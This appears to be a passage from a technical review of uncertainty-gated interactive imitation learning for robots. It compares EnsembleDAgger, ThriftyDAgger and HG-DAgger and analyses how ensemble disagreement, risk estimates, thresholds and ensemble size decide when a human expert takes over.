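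The value of τ can also matter a lot, contrary to what Menda and colleagues expected. In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2025) ran EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots, including a version of HalfCheetah. In the squared units used here, χ was 0.01 and τ was either 1 or 0.01. With the larger τ, the robot often acted differently from the expert, and its scores during data collection dropped sharply. With the smaller τ, the expert acted most of the time and scores stayed high, but the trained policies coped less well with random disturbances. So in these tasks the doubt rule alone did little to restrain the learner. This may be because the ten ensemble members shared every layer except the last and so were too similar to disagree often.

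Kobayashi also tried the looser setting on a real four-legged robot that scoops up balls with a net while a human steers. Early in the runs, the learner kept control despite making wrong movements. To get control back, the operator deliberately exaggerated their commands, which pushed the discrepancy over its threshold. The robot then switched abruptly to those commands and hit walls before the operator could react. There was only one such trial, because the work was too tiring to repeat. Still, it shows that a person who knows the gate's rule may change their actions to trigger it, a weakness that tests with program experts cannot reveal. The changed actions then enter the training data.

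A careful search can find good thresholds in simulation. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) compared three methods using the best thresholds found for each, and EnsembleDAgger's learner had the highest median score on HalfCheetah. The whole project took about 1,000 training runs. On a real robot, such a search would mean letting the learner control the robot under thresholds that turn out to be too loose.

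A threshold that suits an early learner may also be wrong for a later one. Cai and colleagues object that a fixed threshold can keep triggering expert takeover where the learner is already competent, and give an example of driving on a curve. The pendulum results are more favorable, since the permitted region grew from round to round with χ held fixed. Researchers have since proposed ways to set the threshold from data. Kelly and colleagues learn it from the moments when a human takes over, and Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adjust an uncertainty estimate during the task as the expert's actions come in. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, still count calibration for each task and policy among the main drawbacks of gates that rely on a policy's uncertainty.

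### Where familiarity and safety separate

Menda and colleagues admit a second limitation, which a better threshold search can't fix. In bottleneck states, where the task tolerates the least error, the ensemble members tend to agree, so the doubt rule lets the learner act. Lowering χ enough to prevent this would also make the expert act in most of the easier states, where the members agree no more closely.

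The discrepancy rule could catch an error in a bottleneck, but only if the expert is already present and τ is small enough for the tightest part of the task. In simulation and on a real arm, Oh and Matsubara observed the predicted failure, in which a gate using doubt alone let the learner continue into collisions in narrow passages.

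## What does the novelty gate add in ThriftyDAgger?

Ensemble members can agree in a bottleneck state, so ThriftyDAgger adds a trigger that does not depend on disagreement, based on the estimated risk that the robot will fail at its task. It also keeps EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule, here called novelty. Hoque and colleagues tested the method with each trigger removed in turn, and their results allow a rough estimate of what disagreement contributes.

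### A threshold set by a budget

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the averaged variance of the ring-and-peg example. If an action has d components, and Varⱼ(s) is the variance of the five policies' proposals for component j in state s, then

Novelty(s) = (Var₁(s) + … + Var_d(s)) / d.

Averaging can hide a sharp disagreement about a single component, but it gives the gate one number to compare with a threshold.

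The user sets this threshold indirectly by choosing a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot should request a takeover. The method collects the novelty values of all states the robot has visited under its own control and sets the threshold at their (1 − α) quantile. With α = 0.01, the value in the experiments, the human takes over when a state's novelty exceeds that of 99% of the visited states. The method recalculates the threshold after every episode.

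This avoids the guesswork of setting EnsembleDAgger's χ, but it makes the threshold relative, so the budget roughly fixes how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how often it needs help. If an early policy spends 10% of its steps in unfamiliar states, the 99th percentile probably lies well inside that group, and the milder cases don't trigger a takeover. A very good policy has the opposite problem, because some of its states will always be in the top 1%, even if it could handle all of them.

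### Why novelty takes priority over risk

A separate neural network estimates the probability that the robot would reach the goal if it took its proposed action in a given state and continued alone. The risk is one minus this estimate. The network learns from both the robot's and the human's steps. Its training target is 1 in a goal state and, in any other state, 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next step. Over the longest allowed episode of 175 steps, the 0.9999 factor lowers the estimate by less than 2%, so the estimate stays close to the probability of success.

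The human takes over if novelty exceeds its threshold or risk exceeds its own threshold, which the method also sets at the 99th percentile. A novel state therefore triggers a takeover whatever its estimated risk. Hoque and colleagues want this because the risk network is a learned function, which they trust only near its training data. In an unfamiliar state, it might output a low risk for no good reason, so the novelty rule also protects the robot from such errors.

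The protection is incomplete because ThriftyDAgger infers novelty from the policies' disagreement. If all five policies agree in a state that no data covers, the gate relies on a risk estimate that also lacks data for that state.

On their project page, Hoque and colleagues show an example of each alarm from early in training. In one episode, the robot fails to grasp the ring and ends up in a state novel enough to trigger a takeover. In the other, the ring starts in a position difficult for the still weak policy, and the risk alarm fires. They also argue that the risk estimate can be coarse, because it only has to pick out states in which the robot clearly needs help.

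### Why control returns by comparing actions

Like the later method of Cai and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger ends a takeover by comparing the robot's action with the human's, which is a more direct measure of the robot's error than variance. The human keeps control until two conditions hold:

- the squared distance between the robot's action and the human's is below its average over the states in which the human has acted;
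- the estimated risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited.

Like EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule, the first condition catches confident mistakes, but it can also be met when the robot's action matches the human's by chance. ThriftyDAgger partly guards against this by applying the novelty rule again at the next time step. If the robot's policies still disagree strongly when it gets control back, the human takes over again immediately.

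The risk condition is much stricter for returning control than for starting a takeover, with a threshold at the median instead of the 99th percentile. This prevents rapid switching but makes takeovers long. In the ring-and-peg task from the first section, Hoque and colleagues' training totals work out to about 49 human actions per takeover, compared with about 11 without the risk estimate. The budget limits the number of requests but not how long the human works, so with a budget of 1%, the human still performed 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps.

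### How often each alarm fired

On the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues report a switching rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. About 41% of the switches were therefore due to risk, in states that the system classified as familiar but dangerous.

This share doesn't measure how often familiar states are dangerous, because both thresholds sit at the 99th percentile and each rate would be close to 1% largely by design. It is more informative that the risk rate did not fall to nearly zero. If the riskiest 1% of states had also been the most novel 1%, the novelty alarm would have covered them all, leaving the risk alarm nothing to add. The two signals evidently picked out mostly different states. These rates don't show whether the states with high estimated risk really were dangerous.

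The percentages also can't be shares of all training steps. Together they would imply 194 takeovers in 10,000 steps, but Hoque and colleagues count 84. So the split between the two alarms is more useful than the absolute rates.

### Removing one alarm at a time

To test the two gates, Hoque and colleagues trained one version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty gate and another without the risk gate. Each trained policy then attempted the ring-and-peg task 100 times alone and 20 times with a human available. The last column of the table gives the number of human actions collected during training, excluding the initial demonstrations.

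| Gate | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers in training | New human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 84 | 4,153 |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 60 | 2,555 |
| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 87 | 936 |

The gap between 73 and 49 successes is too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts, since the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 37 percentage points. But that interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. Hoque and colleagues appear to have trained each version once, and a second run with new takeovers could have produced a better or worse policy.

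The larger difficulty is that each gate collected its own training data. The full method gathered over four times as many new human actions as the novelty-only version and 1.6 times as many as the risk-only version, so some of its advantage may come from having more data rather than from the timing of its requests. The comparison with a human-run gate, whose policy succeeded in 57 of 100 trials, has the same problem. Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests are as informative as those of a human who knows the task, but ThriftyDAgger also collected about 2.4 times as many new human actions as the human-run gate.

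The novelty-only version succeeded 49 times in 100, while behavior cloning succeeded only 24 times despite receiving more extra data (1,317 state-action pairs from ordinary demonstrations). This suggests that disagreement directed the human to useful states, and that the quantity of data isn't the whole explanation. The novelty-only version also matched the risk-only version's success rate with little more than a third as much new data. This doesn't prove that each human action in the novelty-only version was more useful, because additional data often brings diminishing returns.

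The attempts with help available come closer to testing the gates, because the two reduced versions had the same 49% success rate alone. At that rate, each would succeed in about ten of 20 attempts without help. With help, the novelty-only version succeeded in 18 and the risk-only version in 12, a gain that could easily be chance. The difference between the two gates is less certain than the novelty-only gate's gain over working alone. If both systems were equally reliable, ten failures in 40 attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

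The policies may also have failed in different places despite their equal success rates. The risk-only gate had another disadvantage because it called the human 12 times over its 20 attempts, compared with 30 times for the novelty-only gate. A lower risk threshold might have closed part of the gap.

The reported averages imply that eight of the risk-only gate's 12 takeovers happened during its eight failed attempts, all of which ran to the time limit. The human performed about 16 actions per takeover in those attempts. The takeovers may have come too late, or the robot may have got into trouble again after regaining control. Without the novelty gate, nothing would have stopped the robot from drifting into states where the risk estimate was unreliable.

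The difference between 20 and 18 successes is too small to show that the risk alarm makes a trained robot more reliable when help is available. If both systems were equally reliable, two failures in 40 attempts would both fall on the same system almost half the time. The main evidence for the risk alarm is the better policy, but the difference in data makes that improvement hard to attribute to the alarm.

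### A harder task

In an appendix, Hoque and colleagues repeat the ablation on a block-stacking task, which they consider harder than threading the ring. The robot has to pick up one cube and place it on another, and both cubes start in random positions. The appendix gives success with help only for the training period.

| Gate | Success alone | Success with help, in training | Takeovers in training | New human actions |
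|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 52/100 | 111/120 | 153 | 4,196 |
| Risk only | 8/100 | 23/69 | 37 | 1,922 |
| Novelty only | 31/100 | 47/79 | 109 | 841 |

The evidence for disagreement is stronger here. The risk-only version collected more than twice as much new data as the novelty-only version, yet its policy succeeded about a quarter as often. The amount of data can't explain this result, because the weaker policy had more. The risk-only version did not do meaningfully better than behavior cloning, which succeeded five times in 100.

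One possible reason is that a risk estimate needs some variety in outcomes before it can rank states. If the early policy almost always fails, nearly every state is risky, and the riskiest 1% may not be where a demonstration would help most. Disagreement doesn't depend on success, so it can be used to bring in the human at unfamiliar states from the first episode. Hoque and colleagues did not test this explanation.

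The risk alarm made more difference in block stacking than in the ring-and-peg task. During ring-and-peg training, the novelty-only version succeeded with help in 72 of 81 episodes, nearly the same rate as the full method (76 of 86). In block stacking, its rate was 59%, compared with 93% for the full method. Its takeovers were also shorter, at about eight human actions instead of 27. Removing the risk estimate changes both when takeovers begin and when they end, so the ablation doesn't show whether the additional alarms or the longer takeovers mattered more.

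Hoque and colleagues also tested the full method on a surgical robot that routes a cable around pegs using camera images, and in a user study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The simulated robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 under the next best methods. Neither experiment included a version with one alarm removed.

### The same two signals in other systems

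*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) provides a cleaner ablation by keeping the policy fixed and changing only the gate. It compares a novelty detector, a failure detector and the two together on two simulated tasks, nut assembly and threading. The combination performed best. The novelty detector detected unfamiliar states at a coarse level, while the failure detector picked up subtle changes in bottleneck states that the novelty detector could miss. This supports ThriftyDAgger's argument that a gate needs both kinds of signal, although the test used a different system.

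Because ThriftyDAgger combines the signals with "or", a false alarm from either one interrupts the human. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared "or" with "and" for a pair of signals, one based on unusual observations and one on how widely a policy's generated actions vary. Requiring both gave far fewer false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures, while accepting either gave earlier and more sensitive warnings. Using "and" would defeat ThriftyDAgger's purpose, because a familiar but risky state would then never trigger a takeover.

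A later paper, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), simulated 100 robot hands manipulating cubes, with ten programs acting as experts to help them. When the trained policies ran without expert control, those trained with disagreement alone achieved 3,032 successes and those trained with disagreement plus an estimate of success achieved 4,296, averaged over three runs. But policies trained with randomly assigned help achieved 7,360. The methods did not receive equal amounts of expert time, so random assignment may have done better because it collected more data. The ring-and-peg ablation also fails to separate the effect of when a gate calls for help from the effect of how much data it gathers, and in *Fleet-DAgger* the effect of data may be large enough to reverse the ranking.

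## How is disagreement turned into a number?

A gate compares a single number with a threshold, but an ensemble of five policies, each producing five motion commands for an arm, outputs 25 numbers at every time step. The gate's designer has to choose how to combine them into one, and that choice can determine which of two states triggers a takeover.

### Four measures of the same proposals

Suppose the M members of an ensemble each propose an action with d components, and let vⱼ be the variance of the M proposals for component j. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues average these variances over the components. Kelly and colleagues treat them as a vector and take its length, √(v₁² + … + v_d²). A third measure is the largest variance. A fourth is the average distance between two members' actions, taken over all pairs of members.

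The following example has five members and two components, an arm movement and a gripper command (−1 opens the gripper and 1 closes it).

- **Gripper split:** the arm movements are 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, and the gripper commands are −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. The variances are 0.0002 and 0.96.
- **Arm split:** the arm movements are 0.3, −0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and all five gripper commands are the same. The variances are 0.052 and 0.

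| Measure | Gripper split, raw | Arm split, raw | Gripper split, scaled | Arm split, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.48 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 2.6 |
| Length of the variance vector | 0.96 | 0.052 | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| Largest variance | 0.96 | 0.052 | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.21 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 3.2 |

All four raw measures are higher for the gripper split, and the average variance is 18 times higher. With a threshold of 0.1 on that average, only the gripper split would bring in the expert. Yet the arm split may be the more dangerous state. In the gripper split, the members might differ only in whether they close the gripper now or a fraction of a second later. In the arm split, two members would move the arm one way, two would move it the other way, and one would keep it still. The mean of these actions is zero, so the arm would stay still even though four of the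 five members would move it.

The gripper dominates because of its units. Its command jumps between −1 and 1, so the variance is 0.64 when just one of five members disagrees with the rest, while arm movements in this example never exceed 0.3. Writing the arm's movements in units ten times smaller would make their variance 100 times larger and reverse the ranking, although the robot would behave as before.

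A common remedy is to divide each component by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. The scaled columns assume a standard deviation of 0.1 for the arm and 1 for the gripper, and the arm split now scores higher on every measure. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) scales the commands of a two-armed robot this way, although its gate compares a policy's planned actions with those recorded at similar-looking moments of successful runs, rather than using an ensemble. If a component hardly moved in the demonstrations, its standard deviation is tiny, and scaling makes trivial disagreement about it look enormous. The standard deviation also reflects how much a component usually moves, which may have little to do with how much error the task allows.

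For arms whose policies command movement through space, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, compare only the change in position and leave out rotation and the gripper. This prevents disagreement about the gripper from dominating the score, but it also means that a disagreement about whether to let go of an object doesn't affect the score.

### What the combining step loses

Averaging variance across a robot's components hides more disagreement when there are more components. Chen and colleagues also control a humanoid robot with 29 components, where a sharp disagreement about one joint would add only 1/29 of its variance to the average. Taking the largest variance avoids this, but the largest of 29 fluctuating values is high more often than any one of them, so a robot with more joints needs a higher threshold. Tang and Zhi compromise by computing a score for each arm and using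 the worse one, so that a good score for one arm can't hide a bad score for the other.

The mean pairwise distance is closely related to the variances. Squaring the distances before averaging gives the sum of the component variances multiplied by 2M/(M − 1), or 2.5 for five members, so the result adds no information to that sum. Without squaring, a few large differences count for less, which is why the two raw states differ by only a factor of four on this measure. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several measures for ensembles that predict a system's next state, including the largest pairwise distance. A single outlying member can determine that value, and adding members can raise it but not lower it.

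None of these variance measures records whether components vary together. For example, members might disagree about a car's speed and steering in such a way that each proposes a sensible combination, slow with a sharp turn or fast with a gentle one. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, use the full covariance matrix Σ of five members in a car racing simulator. They reduce it to one number with the formula

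u = aᵀ Σ a,

where a is the action the car takes, consisting of steering and a combined throttle and brake command. This measures disagreement only along the direction of a, and it also depends on the action's size. Halving the action cuts u to a quarter, and if the car neither steers, brakes nor accelerates, u is zero however much the members disagree. Petrazzini and Antonelo use u to compute a training reward, where they report large gains with few demonstrations. As a gate it would have an obvious hole, since a robot that responds to an unfamiliar state by doing nothing would never call for help.

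### Votes and probabilities

Some policies choose from a short list of actions. In the racing game of Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, these are forward, backward, left and right. Variance makes no sense for such labels, but one can count votes. If nₖ of the M members choose action k, the vote entropy is

−Σₖ (nₖ/M) log₂(nₖ/M).

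Vote entropy is 0 when all members agree and 0.97 bits when five members split three to two. With two actions, the maximum is 1 bit, at an even split, which is what Seung and colleagues looked for in their committee.

Vote entropy ignores how strongly each member prefers its choice. Suppose three members give "left" a probability of 51% and "right" 49%, while the other two have these numbers reversed. The vote is three to two, but the members hardly disagree. They have all learned that the expert goes either way about equally often. The mutual information between action and member accounts for this:

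I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

Here pₘ is the list of probabilities that member m gives the actions, p̄ is the average of these lists, and H is entropy, calculated as above but from probabilities instead of vote shares. I is the amount one would learn about the action by finding out which member chose it. In the example, it is less than 0.001 bits. If three members were certain of "left" and two were certain of "right", it would be 0.97 bits, the same as the vote entropy.

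Neither measure accounts for how different the actions are. A split between a gentle and a sharp left turn counts as much as a split between left and right, though only the second could lead a car into an obstacle straight ahead.

### Separating the expert's variation from missing data

The same separation is possible for continuous actions if each member outputs a variance σₘ² along with its mean action μₘ. The variance of all the members' predictions combined is then

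(1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the spread of the means and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average of the members' own variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the expert's actions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the sum as one of its measures. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains why the separation needs an ensemble: in a noisy environment, the variance that a single model learns mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

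A gate should use only the first term, the epistemic one. Suppose the arm movements from the gripper split come from a state where the expert's own movements vary a lot, so that each member predicts a variance of 0.04 and the total is 0.0402. Suppose also that each member in the arm split predicts a variance of 0.002, for a total of 0.054. The totals are close, but the epistemic terms are 0.0002 and 0.052, a ratio of 260. With a threshold of 0.03 on the total, the gate would call the expert in both states, even though the first is familiar and another demonstration there would teach the robot very little.

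The separation is imperfect. In the earlier straight-line example, the variance among the fitted lines was proportional to the expert's scatter, so an erratic expert also raises the epistemic term until there are enough demonstrations to average the scatter out. In an unfamiliar state, the members' predicted variances are also extrapolated, just as their means are.

Each member of EnsembleDAgger's ensemble predicts a single action without a variance. Menda and colleagues point out that the spread among these actions still captures epistemic uncertainty, so a plain ensemble provides the term the gate uses. But it can't be used to measure how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert.

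### Smoothing and counting over time

Disagreement fluctuates from one time step to the next, and a gate that reacts to each spike would keep interrupting the expert. To avoid this, the gate can average recent readings or wait for several high readings in a row. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) report in *Diff-DAgger* that waiting significantly reduces false alarms.

If 5% of readings in familiar states exceed the threshold, an episode with 200 such readings contains about ten false alarms. If readings were independent, requiring two high readings in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every two episodes. But a robot's successive states resemble each other, so high readings tend to cluster and the real benefit is smaller.

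Averaging readings and counting high ones respond to different patterns. Four readings of 0.2 and one of 5 average 1.16, so with a threshold of 1, a single spike can trigger a gate that averages but not one that needs more than one high reading. Tang and Zhi combine the two methods by averaging the last five readings of how far the planned actions are from recorded ones and requiring two rejections in a row. They don't average their measure of visual similarity, because earlier good matches could then mask a sudden change in the scene.

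Both remedies add delay. Tang and Zhi's gate takes a reading five times a second, so waiting for another reading adds 0.2 seconds. That hardly matters in towel folding, but a car at 30 meters per second travels 6 meters in that time.

Many current policies plan a sequence of actions at once, which makes disagreement harder to measure. Lee and colleagues warn that variance over the whole sequence can grow very large as the plans diverge, while using a shorter part of it can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose two ensemble members plan gripper positions that drift apart by 1 millimeter per step. They are 1 millimeter apart after one step and 4 centimeters apart after 40, so the squared distance is 1,600 times as large even though the disagreement per step hasn't changed. If the policy expresses the same plans as movements per step instead of positions, the difference stays at 1 millimeter,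 so the plans can get a very different score.

Chen and colleagues give later actions less weight. Their score compares two plans drawn at random from one policy, not from an ensemble, but the weighting would work for either. It is

Σₕ γʰ Δₕ / Σₕ γʰ,

where Δₕ is the distance between the two plans at step h, counted from zero, and γ is at most 1. For the humanoid, they compare up to 12 steps with γ = 0.8. With all 12, the first action has 21% of the total weight and the last less than 2%. This suits a robot that will soon make a new plan anyway. It also discards most of the evidence that two plans start alike but lead to different places, which might have been the earliest warning.

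A robot that plans sequences of actions may also take readings less often. If it takes a reading only when it makes a new plan, and each plan has it carry out eight actions, a rule that requires two high readings lets it complete eight actions after the first high reading. Tang and Zhi avoid a long wait by checking after every six actions, although their policy plans 100 at a time.

### What counts as a high reading?

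A variance of 0.026 can't be interpreted on its own. Menda and colleagues' doubt thresholds for the runner were 20 to 500 times their threshold for the pendulum, and neither helps in choosing one for a third robot. A threshold has to be set relative to a reference, usually the training data, the states the robot has visited, or the moments when a human took over.

**Training data.** The simplest method is to run the ensemble on the demonstrations and set the threshold at a high percentile of the resulting scores. Petrazzini and Antonelo use the 98th percentile and Chen and colleagues the 95th. Biré and colleagues instead multiply the mean score by a factor, which they had to tune. For EnsembleDAgger's doubt threshold, they chose a factor of 1.5 in the racing game and 0.5 in a maze, which puts the maze threshold below the average disagreement in the training states.

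This reference is weak because training has made the members agree in exactly these states. The more closely they fit the data, the lower the threshold becomes, and disagreement in ordinary new states may then exceed it. Tang and Zhi avoid this by setting aside six of 36 demonstrations per task and computing the thresholds only on those, which leaves less data for training.

Even a well-estimated percentile controls only how often the gate fires in familiar states. Chen and colleagues applied the same rule, which fires after two readings in a row above the 95th percentile, to several policies. For one policy under seven kinds of disturbance, the rule fired in 78% to 100% of failed episodes and 9% to 43% of successful ones. For another policy on a different set of tasks, it fired in only 24% of failures and 8% of successes.

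They also varied the percentile, and the results show that the best threshold can depend greatly on what goes wrong. When the robot started in an unusual position, raising the percentile from 85 to 99 lowered its success rate from 84.2% to 76.2%. With sensor noise, the same change raised the success rate from 79.5% to 89.6%. Under noise, the robot did worse at the 85th percentile than with no corrections (86.2%). The takeovers were single corrective movements computed by a program, so these results may not carry over to human experts.

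ThriftyDAgger uses its budget to set the threshold from states the robot has reached under its own control. These states include the robot's mistakes, which the demonstrations lack, but the threshold then depends on how well the current policy performs.

HG-DAgger derives its threshold from the moments when a human decides to take over. Unlike the previous two references, these moments involve a person's judgment of danger.

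### A threshold from a driver's takeovers

In HG-DAgger, a human driver decides when to take over from the learner during training. The learner is an ensemble that outputs a steering angle and a speed for a car on a two-lane road. The training data starts with 10,000 examples of ordinary driving, and HG-DAgger then adds only the driver's actions during takeovers.

The ensemble's disagreement doesn't affect who drives, but at each takeover the system logs the current doubt, which is the length of the vector of the two variances. After training, the threshold τ is set to the mean of the last quarter of the log. With 40 takeovers, that would be the mean of the last ten values. Here τ is a limit on doubt, unlike EnsembleDAgger's τ. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because those takeovers involved policies close to the final one, and they average the whole quarter so that τ doesn't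 depend on just a few takeovers.

The choice of units strongly affects this doubt measure. If steering is in radians and speed in meters per second, a spread of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) has a variance of 0.01, while a spread of 1 meter per second has a variance of 1. Disagreement about steering therefore hardly affects the result unless the outputs are rescaled first.

Using the mean also makes τ a lenient threshold for a gate. Some of the logged takeovers must have occurred at doubt below τ, and if the values are spread evenly around the mean, half of them did. In those cases, the gate would not yet have fired when the driver took over. A low percentile of the log would be a more cautious threshold. The log also has no readings from moments when the driver was content to let the car drive, so it can't be used to estimate false alarms.

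Kelly and colleagues tested τ in two ways. The first was the simulated comparison from the first section, in which the trained policy collided and left the road far more often after starting in states above the threshold. When it left the road, it also stayed off longer, for an average of 3.7 seconds instead of 1.6. Kelly and colleagues restricted the starting states to keep the high-doubt group from consisting of absurdly dangerous situations, and to test whether doubt can distinguish between similar states.

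The restriction still allowed starts off the road, because the published range of starting positions is 12 meters wide and the road's two lanes together measure only 6. If many high-doubt starts were off the road, part of the difference between the groups reflects a problem that a simple position check would also have caught. This objection applies less to the collision result than to the result for leaving the road.

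The second test used a policy trained on a real car, with simulated obstacles. Kelly and colleagues divided a map of the road into small cells and marked each safe or unsafe according to the ensemble's doubt there. They compared these labels with the actual layout, counting a cell as occupied if it lay off the road or inside another car. Over 40 random layouts, τ was close to the best possible threshold on every score they examined. In the layout they illustrate, a threshold three times higher marked dangerous areas as safe, and one three times lower marked too much of the free road as unsafe.

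A factor of three in variance is a factor of only 1.7 in the spread of the members' actions, so there is little room for error in setting τ. It is encouraging that a simple average of the doubt readings at takeovers came so close to the best value. However, the test only checks whether cells are free, and Kelly and colleagues note that a car in a free cell may already be unable to avoid a collision. They also left the use of doubt in an automatic gate to future work, so their results support using τ to map where the policy is reliable, but only indirectly support using it to trigger takeovers.

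## How many policies are needed, and what makes them differ?

Kelly and colleagues tested their doubt threshold on maps of a road and got clearly worse results when the threshold was three times higher or lower. A threefold error in the variance would worsen the results just as much. Estimating the variance of a single action component from five ensemble members produces an error that large about 16% of the time.

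### The error in a variance from a few members

An ensemble is a small sample of the policies that training could have produced from the same demonstrations. The gate can only estimate the true variance, which is the variance among all these possible policies. If the policies' outputs are roughly normally distributed, the estimate for one action component has a standard deviation of √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance, where n is the number of members.

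This error can cause a gate to miss states in which it should fire. The last two columns of the table show the chance that the estimate falls below the threshold when the true variance is two or ten times the threshold.

| Members | Relative standard deviation | Missed at twice the threshold | Missed at ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 52% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 26% | 2% |
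| 10 | 0.47 | 12% | under 0.1% |

Five policies are enough to detect large disagreement, but their variance estimate is unreliable near the threshold. Error in the estimate also causes false alarms, and a state whose true variance is half the threshold still triggers a takeover 9% of the time. Adding policies reduces this error slowly, and halving it takes an ensemble of 17.

Waiting for several high readings in a row does little to reduce this error. The policies stay the same until the next training round, and the robot's next state is usually similar to the current one. If five policies happen to agree in an unfamiliar state, they will probably still agree a moment later.

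The normal distribution describes some components poorly. Suppose 90% of the possible policies would open the gripper in a certain state and 10% would close it. The estimated variance would be zero whenever all members chose the same command, which would happen 59% of the time with five members and 35% of the time with ten.

Averaging the variance over several action components reduces the error. For d components with equal variances, and a correlation of r between any two of them, the relative standard deviation of the average is

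√(2/(n − 1)) × √((1 + (d − 1)r²)/d).

With five members and five components, as in ThriftyDAgger's ring-and-peg task, the formula gives an error of 0.32 if the components are independent, 0.45 if r is 0.5, and 0.65 if r is 0.9. Some correlation is likely, because policies that disagree about where to move the arm will differ in several components at once. The second square root never falls below r, so when r is 0.5, averaging over even a humanoid robot's 29 components would not quite halve the error. If one component has a much larger variance than the others, as an unscaled gripper command may, the average is hardly more accurate than that component alone.

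Menda and colleagues point out that the computation needed to train and run the ensemble grows in proportion to its size. Methods that retrain after every episode repeat the training computation each time, although the members can train in parallel.

### Ensemble sizes in use

Menda and colleagues used ten networks for the pendulum, which has one action component, and five for HalfCheetah, which has six action components. The smaller ensemble may have given the steadier estimate. If the six components were independent and the gate averaged their variances, its relative standard deviation would be 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the pendulum. Hoque and colleagues used five networks for both the ring-and-peg task and cable routing. Cable routing has two action components, so its novelty estimate had a relative standard deviation of at least 0.5.

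Biré and colleagues tried ensembles of two, three and five members when they tuned EnsembleDAgger as a baseline for their own method. They chose five for the racing game and HalfCheetah and three for the maze because those settings gave the best final performance. They don't report results for each size, so the differences may have been tiny. For HalfCheetah, they also set the factor for the doubt threshold to zero. The exact size of the variance then no longer affects who acts, so the choice of five there is not evidence that five members measure doubt better than three.

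None of these three papers reports how the number of members affects the quality of takeovers. The closest evidence is about failure detection. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm attempted three tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, with unfamiliar objects in the background. It succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts. The balanced accuracy of the ensemble's alarms, which is the average of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one, was 0.73 with two members and 0.78 with four, a difference of about eight attempts. Nobody took over after an alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger ensemble would have brought help in time.

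In simulation, Römer and colleagues also checked whether the policy succeeded less often at tasks with more disagreement. The number of ensemble members had little effect on this relationship. But they averaged the disagreement over many starting states per task, which probably removed much of the sampling error. A gate can't average this way because it has to work with a single state at a time.

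### Random starting weights and fixed random functions

The simplest way to make an ensemble is to train the same network design on the same data from different random starting weights. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the random order of training batches as another source of variety. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found these two sources sufficient for good performance. The survey also describes randomly altering each member's inputs. For a robot, this could mean cropping or recoloring the camera images differently for each policy.

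Random starting weights produce disagreement only if some of the starting function survives training. Osband and colleagues' 2018 method guarantees that part of it does, by making each member's action the sum of two networks' outputs:

aₘ(s) = fₘ(s) + β pₘ(s).

The network pₘ, called a prior function, keeps its random starting weights throughout. Training adjusts only fₘ, so that the sum fₘ + βpₘ matches the expert's action. The factor β sets the size of the random part.

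Suppose the expert's action in a demonstrated state is 0.5, and the random parts of two members' actions there are 0.3 and −0.1. The trained parts learn to output 0.2 and 0.6, so both members propose 0.5. In an unfamiliar state, the random parts might be −0.4 and 0.2. If the trained parts still output 0.2 and 0.6, the members now propose −0.2 and 0.8.

This works even when the expert's actions contain no noise, a case in which bootstrap samples may produce no disagreement. It can still fail if the trained parts generalize so well that they cancel the random parts far beyond the demonstrations. The designer also has to choose β, because the random parts add little disagreement if it is too small, and the trained parts may not cancel them completely in familiar states if it is too large, which would cause false alarms.

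### Does resampling the demonstrations help?

ThriftyDAgger trains each policy on its own bootstrap sample. A sample as large as the dataset contains about 63% of the distinct state-action pairs, because each pair has about a 37% (1/e) chance of never being drawn. Each policy therefore trained on about 1,700 of the 2,687 pairs in the ring-and-peg demonstrations.

The samples still cover much the same situations, because successive time steps of a demonstration are similar. Suppose only one of the 30 demonstrations contains a certain ten-step recovery movement. The chance that a policy's sample omits all ten steps is about 1 in 20,000. If the system resampled whole demonstrations instead, that chance would be 36%. The policies would then be more likely to disagree during the recovery, which seems right for a situation the expert demonstrated only once, but those trained without the recovery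 would also be worse at it.

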